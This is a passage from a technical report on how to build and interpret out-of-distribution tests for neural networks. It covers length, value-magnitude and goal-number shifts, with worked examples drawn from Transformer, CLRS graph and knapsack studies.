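| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Most answers are a single digit, so a score near 10% is close to guessing. The model that is given the whole computation falls to that level at about twice the training length, while the other model's score declines slowly and only at much greater lengths. A single pooled score would hide this difference and depend on how many test examples came from each bin.

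An evaluator who sorts a random pool of examples by length often finds few long ones. The percentages in the last row are consistent with 55 and 7 correct answers out of 72, the size of the study's smallest length bin. If the row does come from that bin, the 95% confidence interval around 76.4% runs from about 65% to 85%. The evaluator can avoid the shortage of long examples by using a generator that produces inputs of a requested length.

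The evaluator also needs a held-out bin within the training range. If a model fails there, it has not learned the task, and its failure on longer inputs cannot be attributed to length. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), for example, small Transformers could not fit even the training data for parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s.

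This check is easy to overlook. In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) report that models trained from scratch fit the training distribution but had near-zero accuracy on longer inputs. However, those models' in-distribution accuracy was only 5% on reversing strings and 9% on addition, so it could not have fallen much on longer inputs for these two tasks.

### What counts as length?

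The number of elements is only one possible measure of input length. In the subset-sum example, the lists 3, 5, 8 and 13, 15, 18 both have three elements, but the second has twice as many digits. If the model reads one digit at a time, changing the range of values in this way also makes the input longer.

Cai and colleagues define length differently for each type of task: the number of digits in the larger operand for addition, the number of characters for string tasks, and the number of connected cells for mazes. Numbers with more digits are also larger, so adding longer numbers is a length shift for a model that reads digits but would be a value shift for a model that receives each number as a single quantity.

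Yang and colleagues measure the length of the written-out computation instead of the problem's text. One of their expressions is `add(sum_of_squares(2,3), double(4))`, which equals 1 because they keep only the last digit of each result. It contains three numbers and three function names, but its computation takes 100 tokens, and its function calls nest four levels deep.

Yang and colleagues run one test with longer computations and another with nesting deeper than the ten-level maximum in training. As nesting deepens, the model that sees the whole computation steadily loses accuracy, while the other model stays accurate. Neither test holds the other property fixed. Deeper computations usually take more tokens, so some of the loss in the depth test may be due to length.

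For the model that sees one subproblem at a time, the length of the longest subproblem matters more than the total length. In the length test, no training subproblem exceeded 115 tokens. When the researchers removed the test expressions with longer subproblems, accuracy in the farthest bin rose from 76.4% to 85.0%, so unfamiliar subproblem lengths explain part of the decline. They did not affect this model in the depth test, where no subproblem was longer than the longest in training.

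*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) draws a similar distinction in experiments on Sudoku. The total amount of reasoning grows by orders of magnitude between training and test, but the model works in segments of roughly constant length. The paper treats this growth in total reasoning as a much easier problem than handling longer inputs.

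### Text length and reasoning steps in one study

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) test changes in length, task and format on models that write out their intermediate steps (chain of thought). The inputs are strings of letters. One operation shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies a sequence of such operations, so the researchers can change the number of letters and the number of steps independently.

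In the text-length test, models are trained only on four-letter strings and tested on strings of two to six letters. They solve all of the four-letter problems and none of the others. They tend to add or drop letters so that their working is the same length as in training.

This test is severe because nothing in the training data indicates that length can vary. The failure on two and three letters also shows that shorter inputs are not necessarily easier. A model trained on a range of lengths has examples of how the procedure changes with length, so its failure on longer inputs is more informative.

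In the reasoning-step test, the researchers vary the mix of one-step and longer problems while keeping the amount of training data constant. A larger share of one-step problems raises one-step accuracy but lowers two-step accuracy. Models trained on only one of these step counts fail on the other.

The other tests show why it matters to change length separately. A new combination of familiar operations reduces exact accuracy from 100% to 0.01%, even though the strings are not longer than before. The format test inserts, deletes or replaces tokens in the prompt. Insertion hurts performance most, but it also lengthens the prompt. Deletion shortens it, so only replacement changes the format without changing the length.

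Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical bound on the OOD risk. If the loss is never more than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R̂ is the average loss on the n training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. In a length test that uses only new lengths, Δ is 1. The bound is then at least 2B, but the risk cannot exceed B, so the bound gives no information about performance at any particular new length.

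### What changes along with length?

A longer list usually differs from a shorter one in several other ways, even if every element comes from the same range.

**Position codes.** A Transformer processes its input items in parallel, so developers add position codes to record their order. In one common type, the model learns a separate vector for each position. Yang and colleagues use this type and give the model that sees the whole computation 4,096 positions, but its training examples never reach most of them. The untrained vectors may be partly responsible when the model fails on longer computations.

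Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts and support this with a separate experiment that doesn't rely on longer computations. They train models on data where an intermediate value always equals the final answer, then test them on data where this no longer holds. The model that sees the whole computation scores 100% in distribution and 7% in the test, where 93% of its answers are the intermediate value. The experiment shows that such models can learn shortcuts, but it doesn't establish how much of the failure in the length test came from them.

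Altabaa and colleagues find that the type of position code strongly affects whether a small Transformer can handle longer inputs, and that different tasks need different types. A failure with one type is therefore weak evidence about Transformers in general.

**Attention.** A Transformer combines information from different items through attention, which gives each item a weight so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose one item matters and its raw score exceeds that of every other item by s. Among n items, its weight is

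$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

With s = 4, the important item has a weight of 89% in a list of 8 but only 46% in a list of 64. To keep the weight at 89%, s would have to rise by ln 9, or about 2.2. A model trained only on short lists may not have learned to produce such a large gap.

Attention can also fail by focusing on the wrong part of the input. Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned three small pretrained language models to reverse strings of 1 to 10 characters, then tested them on strings of 11 to 50. On the longer strings, attention often stayed concentrated but moved to a distant, irrelevant character. The researchers suspect that the position codes do not work properly at unfamiliar distances.

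They then increased the attention to the correct characters in selected parts of two of the models, which raised accuracy by up to 90 percentage points. This shows that attention caused much of the failure and that the rest of the computation could often handle the longer string. The fix isn't practical, because it requires knowing in advance which characters the model should attend to.

**Extreme values, gaps and repeats.** Suppose an evaluator draws n numbers independently and evenly from the interval between 0 and 1. The chance that all of them are at most t is tⁿ, so the expected maximum is

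$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_0^1 (1-t^n)\,dt = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The expected maximum is 0.889 for 8 numbers and 0.985 for 64. The average gap between neighbouring numbers in sorted order is 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks from 0.111 to 0.015. A model that sorts 64 numbers must therefore make much finer comparisons than it needed for 8, and may fail because of limited precision.

When the inputs are lists of whole numbers from 1 to 10, repeated numbers become more common as the lists get longer. A list of three contains a repeat 28% of the time, and a list of 11 or more always does. Sums also grow with length, which matters when the task includes a goal number.

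In copying, sorting and addition, longer inputs require longer answers. If a model gets each character right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will produce a perfect answer of 10 characters 90% of the time and one of 50 characters 61% of the time. The share of perfect answers therefore falls with length even if the model is no worse at any single step. When Spiegel and colleagues tested a small Llama model on longer strings, it reversed 54% of them perfectly but got 96% of the characters right.

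**Other settings in the generator.** Evaluators sometimes deliberately change other settings along with length, but one of Spiegel and colleagues' tasks keeps the number of memory registers at two. The model follows instructions that write to these registers. When the number of instructions rises from 10 to between 11 and 100, the Llama model's accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.2%.

In another task, the model translates a string using a table of symbols. The string grows from 5 symbols to between 10 and 20, and the table grows from 5 entries to between 10 and 50. Accuracy falls from 94% to 0.5%, but it is unclear whether the longer string or the larger table caused the fall.

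Cai and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their maze task. Each maze cell is a separate token, so a larger grid would introduce tokens that were absent from training. They keep the grid at 8 × 8 and vary how many of its 64 cells the maze connects.

### Lessons from an early graph benchmark

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) identified several of these induced shifts in CLRS, a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms. CLRS represents every problem as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. Models are trained on graphs of 16 nodes and tested on graphs of 64.

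Some algorithms depend on the order of the nodes, so CLRS gives node i in a graph of n nodes the value (i − 1)/n. These values are spread across the range from 0 to 1, and the gap between them shrinks from 1/16 with 16 nodes to 1/64 with 64 nodes.

To isolate the effect of node values, Mahdavi and colleagues took a model that had learned depth-first search (a way of exploring a graph) perfectly on 16 nodes and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. The problem was no larger than in training, but its node values ran only from 0 to 0.25, and the model failed. A drop in performance on the original benchmark could therefore come from the node values as well as the graph's size.

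To fix this, they replaced the regular values with sorted random numbers in about half of the training graphs. The model then had to rely on the order of the values, because their spacing varied. Average accuracy on seven tasks that depend on order rose from 60% to 66%. Accuracy on finding the subarray with the largest sum rose from 27% to 48%, but accuracy on string matching stayed near 8%.

The graphs were also unrepresentative. CLRS usually connects each pair of nodes with probability 0.5, so a node's average number of connections rises from about 7.5 in a 16-node graph to about 31.5 in a 64-node graph. This method rarely produces unusual graphs, which the test may need.

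One task is to find bridges, connections whose removal would split part of a graph in two. A model scored above 98% on the larger test graphs, where nearly all the bridges lay on chains that branched off the main body. The researchers then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two dense communities. In one graph of each pair, a single connection joined the communities and was therefore a bridge. In the other, a second connection also joined them, so the first was not a bridge. The model classified the first connection correctly in both graphs for only 7 pairs (0.7%), whereas random guessing would do so for 25%.

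Mahdavi and colleagues separated graph size from the number of connections per node by generating graphs in which every node has the same number of connections. One test doubles the nodes from 16 to 32, another doubles the connections per node from 4 to 8, and a third doubles both. The table gives the share of graphs on which the model got every node right.

| Task | More nodes | More connections per node | Both |
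|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 3.7% | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim's algorithm) | 53.2% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Topological sorting | 52.0% | 81.0% | 54.1% |
| Breadth-first search | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of nine tasks | 50.8% | 57.8% | 45.2% |

Depth-first search became harder mainly because the graphs were larger, while Prim's algorithm became harder mainly because they had extra connections. The original benchmark changed both at once, so it could not separate the two effects.

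The comparison is still imperfect because the model in the connections test trained on 32-node graphs, while the other two trained on 16-node graphs. An evaluator also cannot hold every property of a graph constant as it grows. With 4 connections per node, a node is linked to 27% of the others in a 16-node graph but 13% in a 32-node graph. Keeping that percentage fixed would raise the number of connections per node, as it did in CLRS. The evaluator has to choose which property to hold fixed and report the choice.

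### What has followed

Later researchers tried to train models to ignore the parts of a longer input that do not affect the current step. Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, use the fact that an algorithm often performs the same step on many inputs. Bubble sort, for example, first compares and swaps 2 and 1 whether the list is 2, 1, 3 or 2, 1, 5, 3. The researchers add items that leave the next step unchanged and train the model to represent that step the same way for the original and extended inputs. This improved results on the larger CLRS test inputs by up to a factor of three.

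According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), a larger model or more training examples often makes little difference to length generalization. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show that longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than additional ones. An evaluator who tries only one training limit N therefore cannot tell how much the result depends on it. Yang and colleagues tried eight limits, from 33 to 1,839 tokens. The duration of training matters too, since *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that models eventually get worse on longer inputs as training continues.

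Most of these results come from small models trained from scratch, and Altabaa and colleagues report that pretrained language models behave differently. Cai and colleagues offer one possible reason. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a 360-million-parameter language model on short addition and maze problems. The later checkpoints, which had been trained on more ordinary text and code, did better on longer problems. Evaluators who fine-tune a pretrained model on short examples control the lengths it is trained on for that task but not the lengths in its pretraining data.

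### Three length regimes and the effect of the random seed

A model can also learn about longer inputs from a related task. Cai and colleagues trained small Transformers on addition with numbers of up to 16 digits, together with two simpler tasks that used up to 32. One was to add each pair of digits without carrying, and the other was to mark where a carry occurs. This creates three regimes for the addition test:

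- From 1 to 16 digits, the model has seen addition problems of that length, and its accuracy quickly becomes high and stable.
- From 17 to 32 digits, it has seen that length only in the related tasks. Accuracy is often much better than without them, but it fluctuates considerably during training.
- Above 32 digits, it has seen no task of that length, and accuracy remains low.

When the researchers replaced the related tasks with longer examples of an unrelated one, copying the first number, addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. The benefit therefore does not come just from training the position codes on longer inputs. A single score for everything above 16 digits would mix lengths at which the model had some relevant training with lengths at which it had none.

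Cai and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which changed the model's initial parameters but not the data. Some runs handled the longer problems well and others did not. Kuo and colleagues saw similar instability in looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. When the number of loops equalled the number of digits, the standard deviation of OOD accuracy across runs was 12.2 percentage points. It was less than 1 point for ordinary Transformers, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond the training lengths. Fixing either the initial parameters or the order of the training data did not remove the instability.

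Kuo and colleagues trace much of this variation to the number of loops, which also changes with length. In training, the number of loops always matched the number of digits, so a model could come to depend on that match. Randomly varying the number of loops by up to 5 during training made the runs more consistent and improved their typical accuracy on longer inputs. Varying it by up to 10 also reduced the spread, but typical accuracy fell back.

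## How is a test on unfamiliar values built, and what else changes with magnitude?

Back de Luca and colleagues call success under a value shift "value generalization". In their definition, the training and test distributions produce lists of the same length, one function gives the correct answer for both, and the test support reaches outside the training support:

$$\text{supp}(D_{\text{test}}) \not\subseteq \text{supp}(D_{\text{train}})$$

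If the training lists in the running example contain three numbers from 1 to 10, a test on three numbers from 1 to 20 meets this condition. The condition is weak because a single new list satisfies it.

### The positional-attention protocol

Back de Luca and colleagues generate their lists as follows:

1. For each training list, they pick a lower and an upper bound at random between −2 and 2.
2. They draw every element of the list evenly from between those bounds.
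3. For each test list, they pick the bounds from the wider range −2c to 2c, where the scale factor c goes up to 10.
4. They reject the bounds and pick again unless the lower one is below −2 or the upper one is above 2.
5. They draw the elements evenly from between the accepted bounds.

With c = 3, they would accept the bounds −1 and 5 but reject −1 and 1.5. The rejection step ensures that at least one bound lies outside the training range, but not that any element does, so a few test lists still contain only familiar values. The researchers show that the share of such lists is at most of order 1/(nc²) for lists of n numbers.

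The random bounds make the lists more varied. If every list used the whole range from −2 to 2, most lists of eight numbers would spread across it and average close to 0. With random bounds, some lists are wide and others are narrow, so a list can be eight numbers near 1.8.

Because of how the bounds are drawn, a larger c both moves the numbers farther from zero and spaces them more widely. Two random points in an interval are on average a third of its length apart, so the bounds of a training list are about 1.3 apart, and those of a test list at c = 10 are about 13 apart. For sorting, the wider gaps should make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart, whereas in a length test the gaps shrink.

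The protocol covers five tasks. In four of them, the model must give an answer for every position in the list, using only the elements up to that point.

| Task | Answer for the list 1.5, −0.5, 1 | Output range for eight numbers from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 1.5, 1, 2 | −16 to 16 |
| Cumulative minimum | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −2 to 2 |
| Cumulative median | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Sorting | −0.5, 1, 1.5 | −2 to 2 |
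| Largest sum of consecutive elements so far | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | −2 to 16 |

All five output ranges grow in proportion to c. The outputs for the minimum, the median and sorting always stay within the range of the numbers in the list. But a sum of eight numbers can be eight times as large as the largest of them, so a model whose training outputs went no higher than 16 may have to produce 160 at c = 10.

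A failure on larger values may therefore come from processing unfamiliar inputs or from producing unfamiliar outputs. For the minimum, an evaluator can separate these causes with lists such as −1, 1.5, 18, which contain a new number but have a familiar answer. For sums, the large numbers would have to nearly cancel, as in 18 and −17.

### What the positional-attention tests found

The experiment compares two small Transformers trained from scratch. In the standard one, the attention weights depend on both the values and positions of the elements. In the positional Transformer, they depend only on the positions, so the weight from element 3 to element 1 is the same whatever numbers the list contains. For lists of eight numbers, both models have four layers.

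The positional Transformer's error stayed much more stable on all five tasks as c increased. The researchers give exact figures for three tasks, from an experiment in which they also tried to repair the models. The table shows the median of the mean squared error, normalized for the scale factor because larger numbers produce larger squared errors even when the relative error is unchanged.

| Task | Model | In-distribution | c = 10 | c = 10 after fine-tuning |
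|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Positional | 0.0000061 | 0.0013 | 0.000013 |
| Cumulative sum | Standard | 0.0000052 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Cumulative minimum | Positional | 0.000010 | 0.00039 | 0.000022 |
| Cumulative minimum | Standard | 0.0000017 | 0.14 | 0.040 |
| Sorting | Positional | 0.00012 | 0.00074 | 0.00012 |
| Sorting | Standard | 0.00091 | 0.52 | 0.069 |

Before fine-tuning, the standard model's error at c = 10 is about 830 times the positional model's on sums, 350 times on minimums and 700 times on sorting. The in-distribution scores do not predict this gap, since the standard model is slightly better there on sums and about six times better on minimums.

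Whether the positional Transformer "generalizes" depends on which of the two standards from the start of this report we use. Its OOD error is low on all three tasks, but hardly comparable to its in-distribution error. The OOD error is about 6 times higher on sorting, 38 times on minimums and over 200 times on sums.

For the fine-tuning, the researchers retrained only the value matrices, which transform each element's content before attention combines the elements. They trained on numbers from the wider range for 20 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 2,000 originally. This returned the positional model close to its in-distribution error but left the standard model far from its own, which suggests that the standard model's errors come partly from which elements it attends to. The last column is not an OOD result, because both models had by then trained on the larger numbers.

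The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap. More training data improved both models in distribution, but it improved only the positional model on larger values. Smaller standard Transformers, which should be less prone to overfitting, did not match the positional model, and neither did standard Transformers with a different position code. The standard model did poorly on larger values even when the lists had only two numbers.

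### How the claim became narrower

The first version of the paper, from 2024, emphasized the gains in value generalization. The version Back de Luca and colleagues published at ICML in 2025 limits the claim to tasks whose solution relies on positional information.

A program can find the minimum of four numbers by comparing elements 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and then the smaller element from each pair. This pattern of comparisons works for any numbers. One standard sorting method also compares neighbouring positions in a fixed order. Positional attention suits these procedures because it can learn one fixed pattern for passing information between positions.

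The published version adds a task that has no fixed pattern of this kind. The model reads a string of letters, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter that followed it, and repeats this up to three times. Where it must look next depends on what it has just found. Standard Transformers solved this task in distribution with as few as three layers, while positional Transformers needed more layers and more data.

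Both models did poorly on the OOD version, in which the strings use the letters f to j instead of a to e. This adds little evidence about attention. Each letter has its own learned vector, and training never adjusted the vectors for f to j, so both models were almost bound to fail. The in-distribution results better support the narrower claim.

In another test, which mixes text with numbers, the model receives labelled values and must find, for example, the smallest value among four named categories. Between training and test, the upper limit on the values rises from 5 to 50, the category numbers change from 1–20 to 21–40, and the distracting labels take a new form. The positional Transformer did better than the standard one, but because all three changes happen together, the result cannot be attributed to magnitude alone.

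### Magnitude inside the network

A network trained to copy numbers can fail on numbers outside its training range. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to output the number they received, using numbers from −5 to 5. The networks differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input. The researchers then tested them on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, where always answering 0 would give an average error of 500.

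| Activation function | Average error |
|---|---|
| Tanh (levels off at −1 and 1) | 493.65 |
| ReLU (turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged) | 83.63 |
| PReLU (a variant of ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs) | 14.66 |
| None | Below 0.0001 |

Larger inputs push the outputs of tanh units close to their limits, so different large numbers produce nearly the same output. Trask and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an agent that had to reach a square on a grid at a specified time. In training, the specified times ranged from 5 to 12. When the specified time was later than 12, the standard agent still arrived at 12, much like the faulty subset-sum program described earlier.

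ReLU networks have no such ceiling, but they have a different limitation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that the output of a simple ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from zero in any fixed direction *v*:

$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v h \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here *t* is the distance from zero, *h* is a further step in the same direction, and β_v is a constant slope. The proof covers two-layer networks under idealized training conditions. In experiments with other depths, widths and training settings, the outputs became almost perfectly linear soon after the inputs left the training range.

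Suppose a network has learned x² perfectly for x from −3 to 3, and beyond 3 it continues in a straight line with slope 6, the slope of x² at 3. At x = 30 it outputs 9 + 6 × 27 = 171, but the correct answer is 900.

Greater accuracy inside the training range does not remove this problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 12 hidden units on x². Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error within the range from 0.399 to 0.052, but the networks' output still consisted of straight segments, and the extra data mainly improved where those segments met. The researchers caution that the theorem is about ReLU. They also measured a network with GELU, a smoother activation function, and its output diverged from the target on both sides of the training range.

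The difficulty of a value test depends on the correct rule. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on squares, square roots and cosines. All five positional-attention tasks are favourable cases because multiplying every number in the list by 10 multiplies every correct answer by 10, so the answers grow linearly in each direction from zero. Success on these tasks gives little reason to expect success on multiplication, where making both numbers 10 times larger makes their product 100 times larger.

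Even with a linear rule, Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when the training data covered only some directions, for example when some inputs were always negative or one input never changed. The range from −2 to 2 covers every direction around zero. A model trained on numbers from 1 to 10 and tested on −20 would face a new direction as well as a larger magnitude.

### Magnitude and attention

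In a Transformer, larger inputs can also change which elements the model attends to. The attention score between two elements is the product of two quantities that the model computes from its inputs, so if both are proportional to the input values, multiplying the list by c multiplies the score by c².

The earlier formula for attention weights shows how strong this effect can be. In a list of eight, an element whose score is 1 higher than all the others has a weight of 28%. Doubling the inputs raises the lead to 4 and the weight to 89%, and tripling them raises the lead to 9 and the weight to 99.9%. Larger inputs therefore concentrate attention, which is the opposite of what longer lists do. In practice the scores also depend on position, so they do not scale exactly this way.

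Back de Luca and colleagues looked for this effect in a standard Transformer that they had trained to sort. They gave it the list 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and so on down to −1.75, and multiplied the list by factors up to 8. This scaling preserves the order of the elements, so the model doesn't need to compare them differently. Yet the attention weights changed dramatically, in some layers even when the numbers only doubled, and the deeper layers changed most. The researchers offer this as a plausible explanation for the standard model's failure, not an established cause.

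The other parts of the network can, in principle, work at any scale. ReLU units can compute the smaller of two numbers exactly:

$$\min(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(a+b)-\text{ReLU}(-a-b)-\text{ReLU}(a-b)-\text{ReLU}(b-a)\big]$$

For 3 and 5 this gives (8 − 0 − 0 − 2)/2 = 3, and for 300 and 500 it gives 300. A positional Transformer can therefore represent a correct minimum procedure for numbers of any size. The value test checks whether training has found a procedure close enough to the correct one.

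### The 2018 program test

For a model that reads digits, larger numbers also lengthen the input. Trask and colleagues avoided this in an early test of whether networks that had learned to run short programs could handle larger numbers. They trained the networks on whole numbers below 100 and tested them on three- and four-digit numbers. The tasks were adding two numbers and evaluating programs with additions, subtractions and if-statements.

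In earlier work on these tasks, the network read each number one character at a time. Trask and colleagues instead passed the whole number as a single value in one step, so 4,271 took up no more of the input than 42. Their network also output a single number, which they rounded and compared with the correct answer digit by digit.

"Neural Arithmetic Logic Units" compares three recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, with a recurrent network connected to the module it introduces, the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU). The NALU has one part for addition and subtraction and another for multiplication and division, with a learned gate that chooses between them. All four models solved the tasks within the training range, but only the one with the NALU continued to work on numbers above that range.

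Some of the paper's other tests are harder to interpret. In one, the network adds up numbers that arrive over time, and the researchers produce larger totals by lengthening the sequence from 10 steps to 1,000. On the longer sequences, a standard recurrent network did barely better than an untrained one at adding two such totals, but the cause could be the sequence length, the size of the totals or both.

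The choice of comparison model also matters. In a test where all the numbers arrive at once, the main results use ReLU6, an activation function that cannot exceed 6, because it did best within the training range. On larger sums, its error was 43% of an untrained network's. The appendix shows that ordinary ReLU had almost no error on the same sums, though its error on differences was still 14.5%.

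### Digits, tokens and single values

Language models usually receive numbers as tokens, and their developers divide numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. The same value shift, from numbers below 100 to larger ones, therefore changes different things:

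| Input format | Below 100 | Three digits | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 1 or 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
| One token for up to three digits | 1 token | 1 token, not used in training | 2 tokens |
| One real number | 1 value | 1 larger value | 1 larger value |

When each digit is one token, larger numbers make longer inputs, so the change is a length shift, and much of the research on arithmetic reports it as one. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which Transformers, with special formatting, handled numbers with two to three times as many digits as in training, at high but not perfect accuracy. The paper's own small models, which are not standard Transformers, were perfectly accurate even on the longest numbers that could be tested.

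These multiples are not comparable with the scale factor c, because going from 20 digits to 40 makes a number about 10²⁰ times larger, while c = 10 adds only one digit.

Tokens for up to three digits keep the length constant up to 999, but each token has its own learned vector, so if a model is trained from scratch on numbers below 100, the vector for 640 is never trained. For counting, *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes failure on unseen number tokens as guaranteed by this representation. The paper also tested a continuous numerical value and a fixed random vector for each number, and with these the absolute error stayed flat as the test was scaled up. A pretrained language model has normally seen all the three-digit tokens, so the same test is less severe for it.

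For numbers of 1,000 or more, the direction of splitting also matters. Splitting from the left turns 1234 into 123 and 4, and 123456 into 123 and 456, so the token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 123,000 in the second. Studies cited in the 2026 paper found that splitting from the left reduces arithmetic accuracy and that splitting from the right, or into single digits, improves it.

Passing a number as one value keeps the input length constant, but the encoding may still work best within a limited range. *xVal* (2023) uses one shared token for all numbers and scales its vector according to the value. Its default version is mainly sensitive to values around 1, and the paper describes additional vectors for larger magnitudes. Testing such a model on values in the thousands may measure the limits of the encoding instead of what the model has learned about arithmetic.

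*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) also encodes any number as a single token, using the binary floating-point format in which computers store real numbers. A group of bits called the exponent records the number's magnitude. The leading exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, and 1 for all others. If a model with this encoding were trained only on numbers between −2 and 2, a value test with numbers outside that range would set this bit to 1 for the first time.

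Evaluators who need written digits can keep the length fixed by padding every number to the same width. Back de Luca and colleagues do something similar when they fine-tune GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on their mixed text-and-number task. They allow two digits before the decimal point and two after it, which is enough for every training and test input. With padding, 3.45 becomes 03.45, the same length as 33.50. But if the training values go no higher than 5, their first digit is always 0, so larger test values have familiar digits in positions where the model has never seen them.

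## What does it mean to shift the target?

A subset-sum model receives its goal number as part of the input, so an evaluator can raise the goal without changing the list. But an evaluator can shift the output range only by choosing new inputs, because the inputs determine the correct answers.

### Moving the goal number

In the running example (three numbers from 1 to 10), we can count how many of the 1,000 possible lists reach each goal. The table uses the same lists in every row and changes only the goals.

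| Goals | Base rate (share of yes answers) | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 (training) | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| 13 to 24 | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| 25 to 36 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

A model that always answers no would seem to improve as the targets moved away from the training range, and in the last row it would be right almost every time. The questions in that row are also very easy, because in over 94% of them the target is larger than the sum of the whole list, and a model only has to compare those two numbers.

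An evaluator can restore the base rate by generating equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples for each goal, but this changes the distribution of the lists. For a goal of 25, a "yes" example needs three numbers that add up to 25, so none can be below 5 and their average is above 8, compared with 5.5 over all lists. If the "no" examples are ordinary random lists, a model can score well by answering "yes" whenever the numbers are large. Using "no" examples that total 24 or 26 would remove this shortcut.

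For longer lists, counting every subset by hand is impractical, but there is a neat way to do it with algebra. Sasamoto, Toyoizumi and Nishimori, in *Statistical Mechanics of an NP-complete Problem*, write one factor for each number on the list and multiply them together. For the list 3, 5, 8 this gives

$$(1+q^3)(1+q^5)(1+q^8)=1+q^3+q^5+2q^8+q^{11}+q^{13}+q^{16}$$

The exponents are the sums that the list can make, and the coefficients count the ways to make each one. The 2 in front of q⁸ means there are two ways to make 8 (8 itself, or 3 + 5). On longer lists, the solutions concentrate around half the total. For example, the numbers from 1 to 8 add up to 36, and 14 subsets add up to 18, eight subsets to 10, and only one to 36.

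The effect of changing the goal therefore depends on its size relative to the list's total. Sasamoto and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the number of solutions when a list has N whole numbers drawn evenly from 1 to L. With N = 20 and a goal of half the total, the formula predicts at least one solution on average until L reaches about 320,000. With a goal of 9% of the total, that limit drops to about 1,400. A yes answer becomes more likely as the goal rises from 9% to 50% of the total, then less likely as it rises further. Readers cannot judge the difficulty from a report that gives the training and test goals but not the totals of the lists.

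### Capacities in the knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable selection whose total weight stays within a capacity. The capacity is the goal number. A yes/no version adds a second goal number, a total value that the selection must reach.

*Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four items, whose weights are 2, 5, 8 and 4 and whose values are 3, 2, 6 and 9. With a capacity of 10 and a required value of 15, the answer is no, because no selection of items meets both conditions. With the same items but a capacity of 12 and a required value of 12, the answer is yes, because the last two items together weigh 12 and are worth 15.

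To compare different lists, Yadav and colleagues divide the capacity by the total weight and the required value by the total value. In random problems with up to 50 items, the chance of a yes falls sharply from near 1 to near 0 around the point where the two fractions are equal. Two standard solving programs also took longest near this point. Raising the required value step by step would therefore take a test from easy questions whose answer is yes, through hard ones, to easy questions whose answer is no. Solving time for a conventional program may not match difficulty for a neural network, but this pattern is a good reason not to treat distance from the training goals as a measure of difficulty.

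*BQ-NCO* (2023) introduces a neural network that builds a solution one item at a time, and its results fit this warning. The network was trained on problems with 200 items and a capacity of 25. Item weights ranged from 0 to 1, so the total weight averaged about 100. The table compares this network with POMO, an earlier neural solver, by optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution's value falls short of the best possible.

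| Capacity | Share of the average total weight | BQ-NCO | POMO (one attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.31% | 5.57% |
| 25 (training) | 25% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.67% | 1.62% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.08% | 0.36% |

Both solvers had their smallest gap at a capacity of 100, where nearly every item fits, even though that is four times the training capacity of 25. POMO had its largest gap at 10, which is much closer to the training capacity. A capacity of 10 was not entirely new to the BQ-NCO network. After choosing an item, it treats the remaining items and capacity as a new problem, so its training included many steps with capacities below 25.

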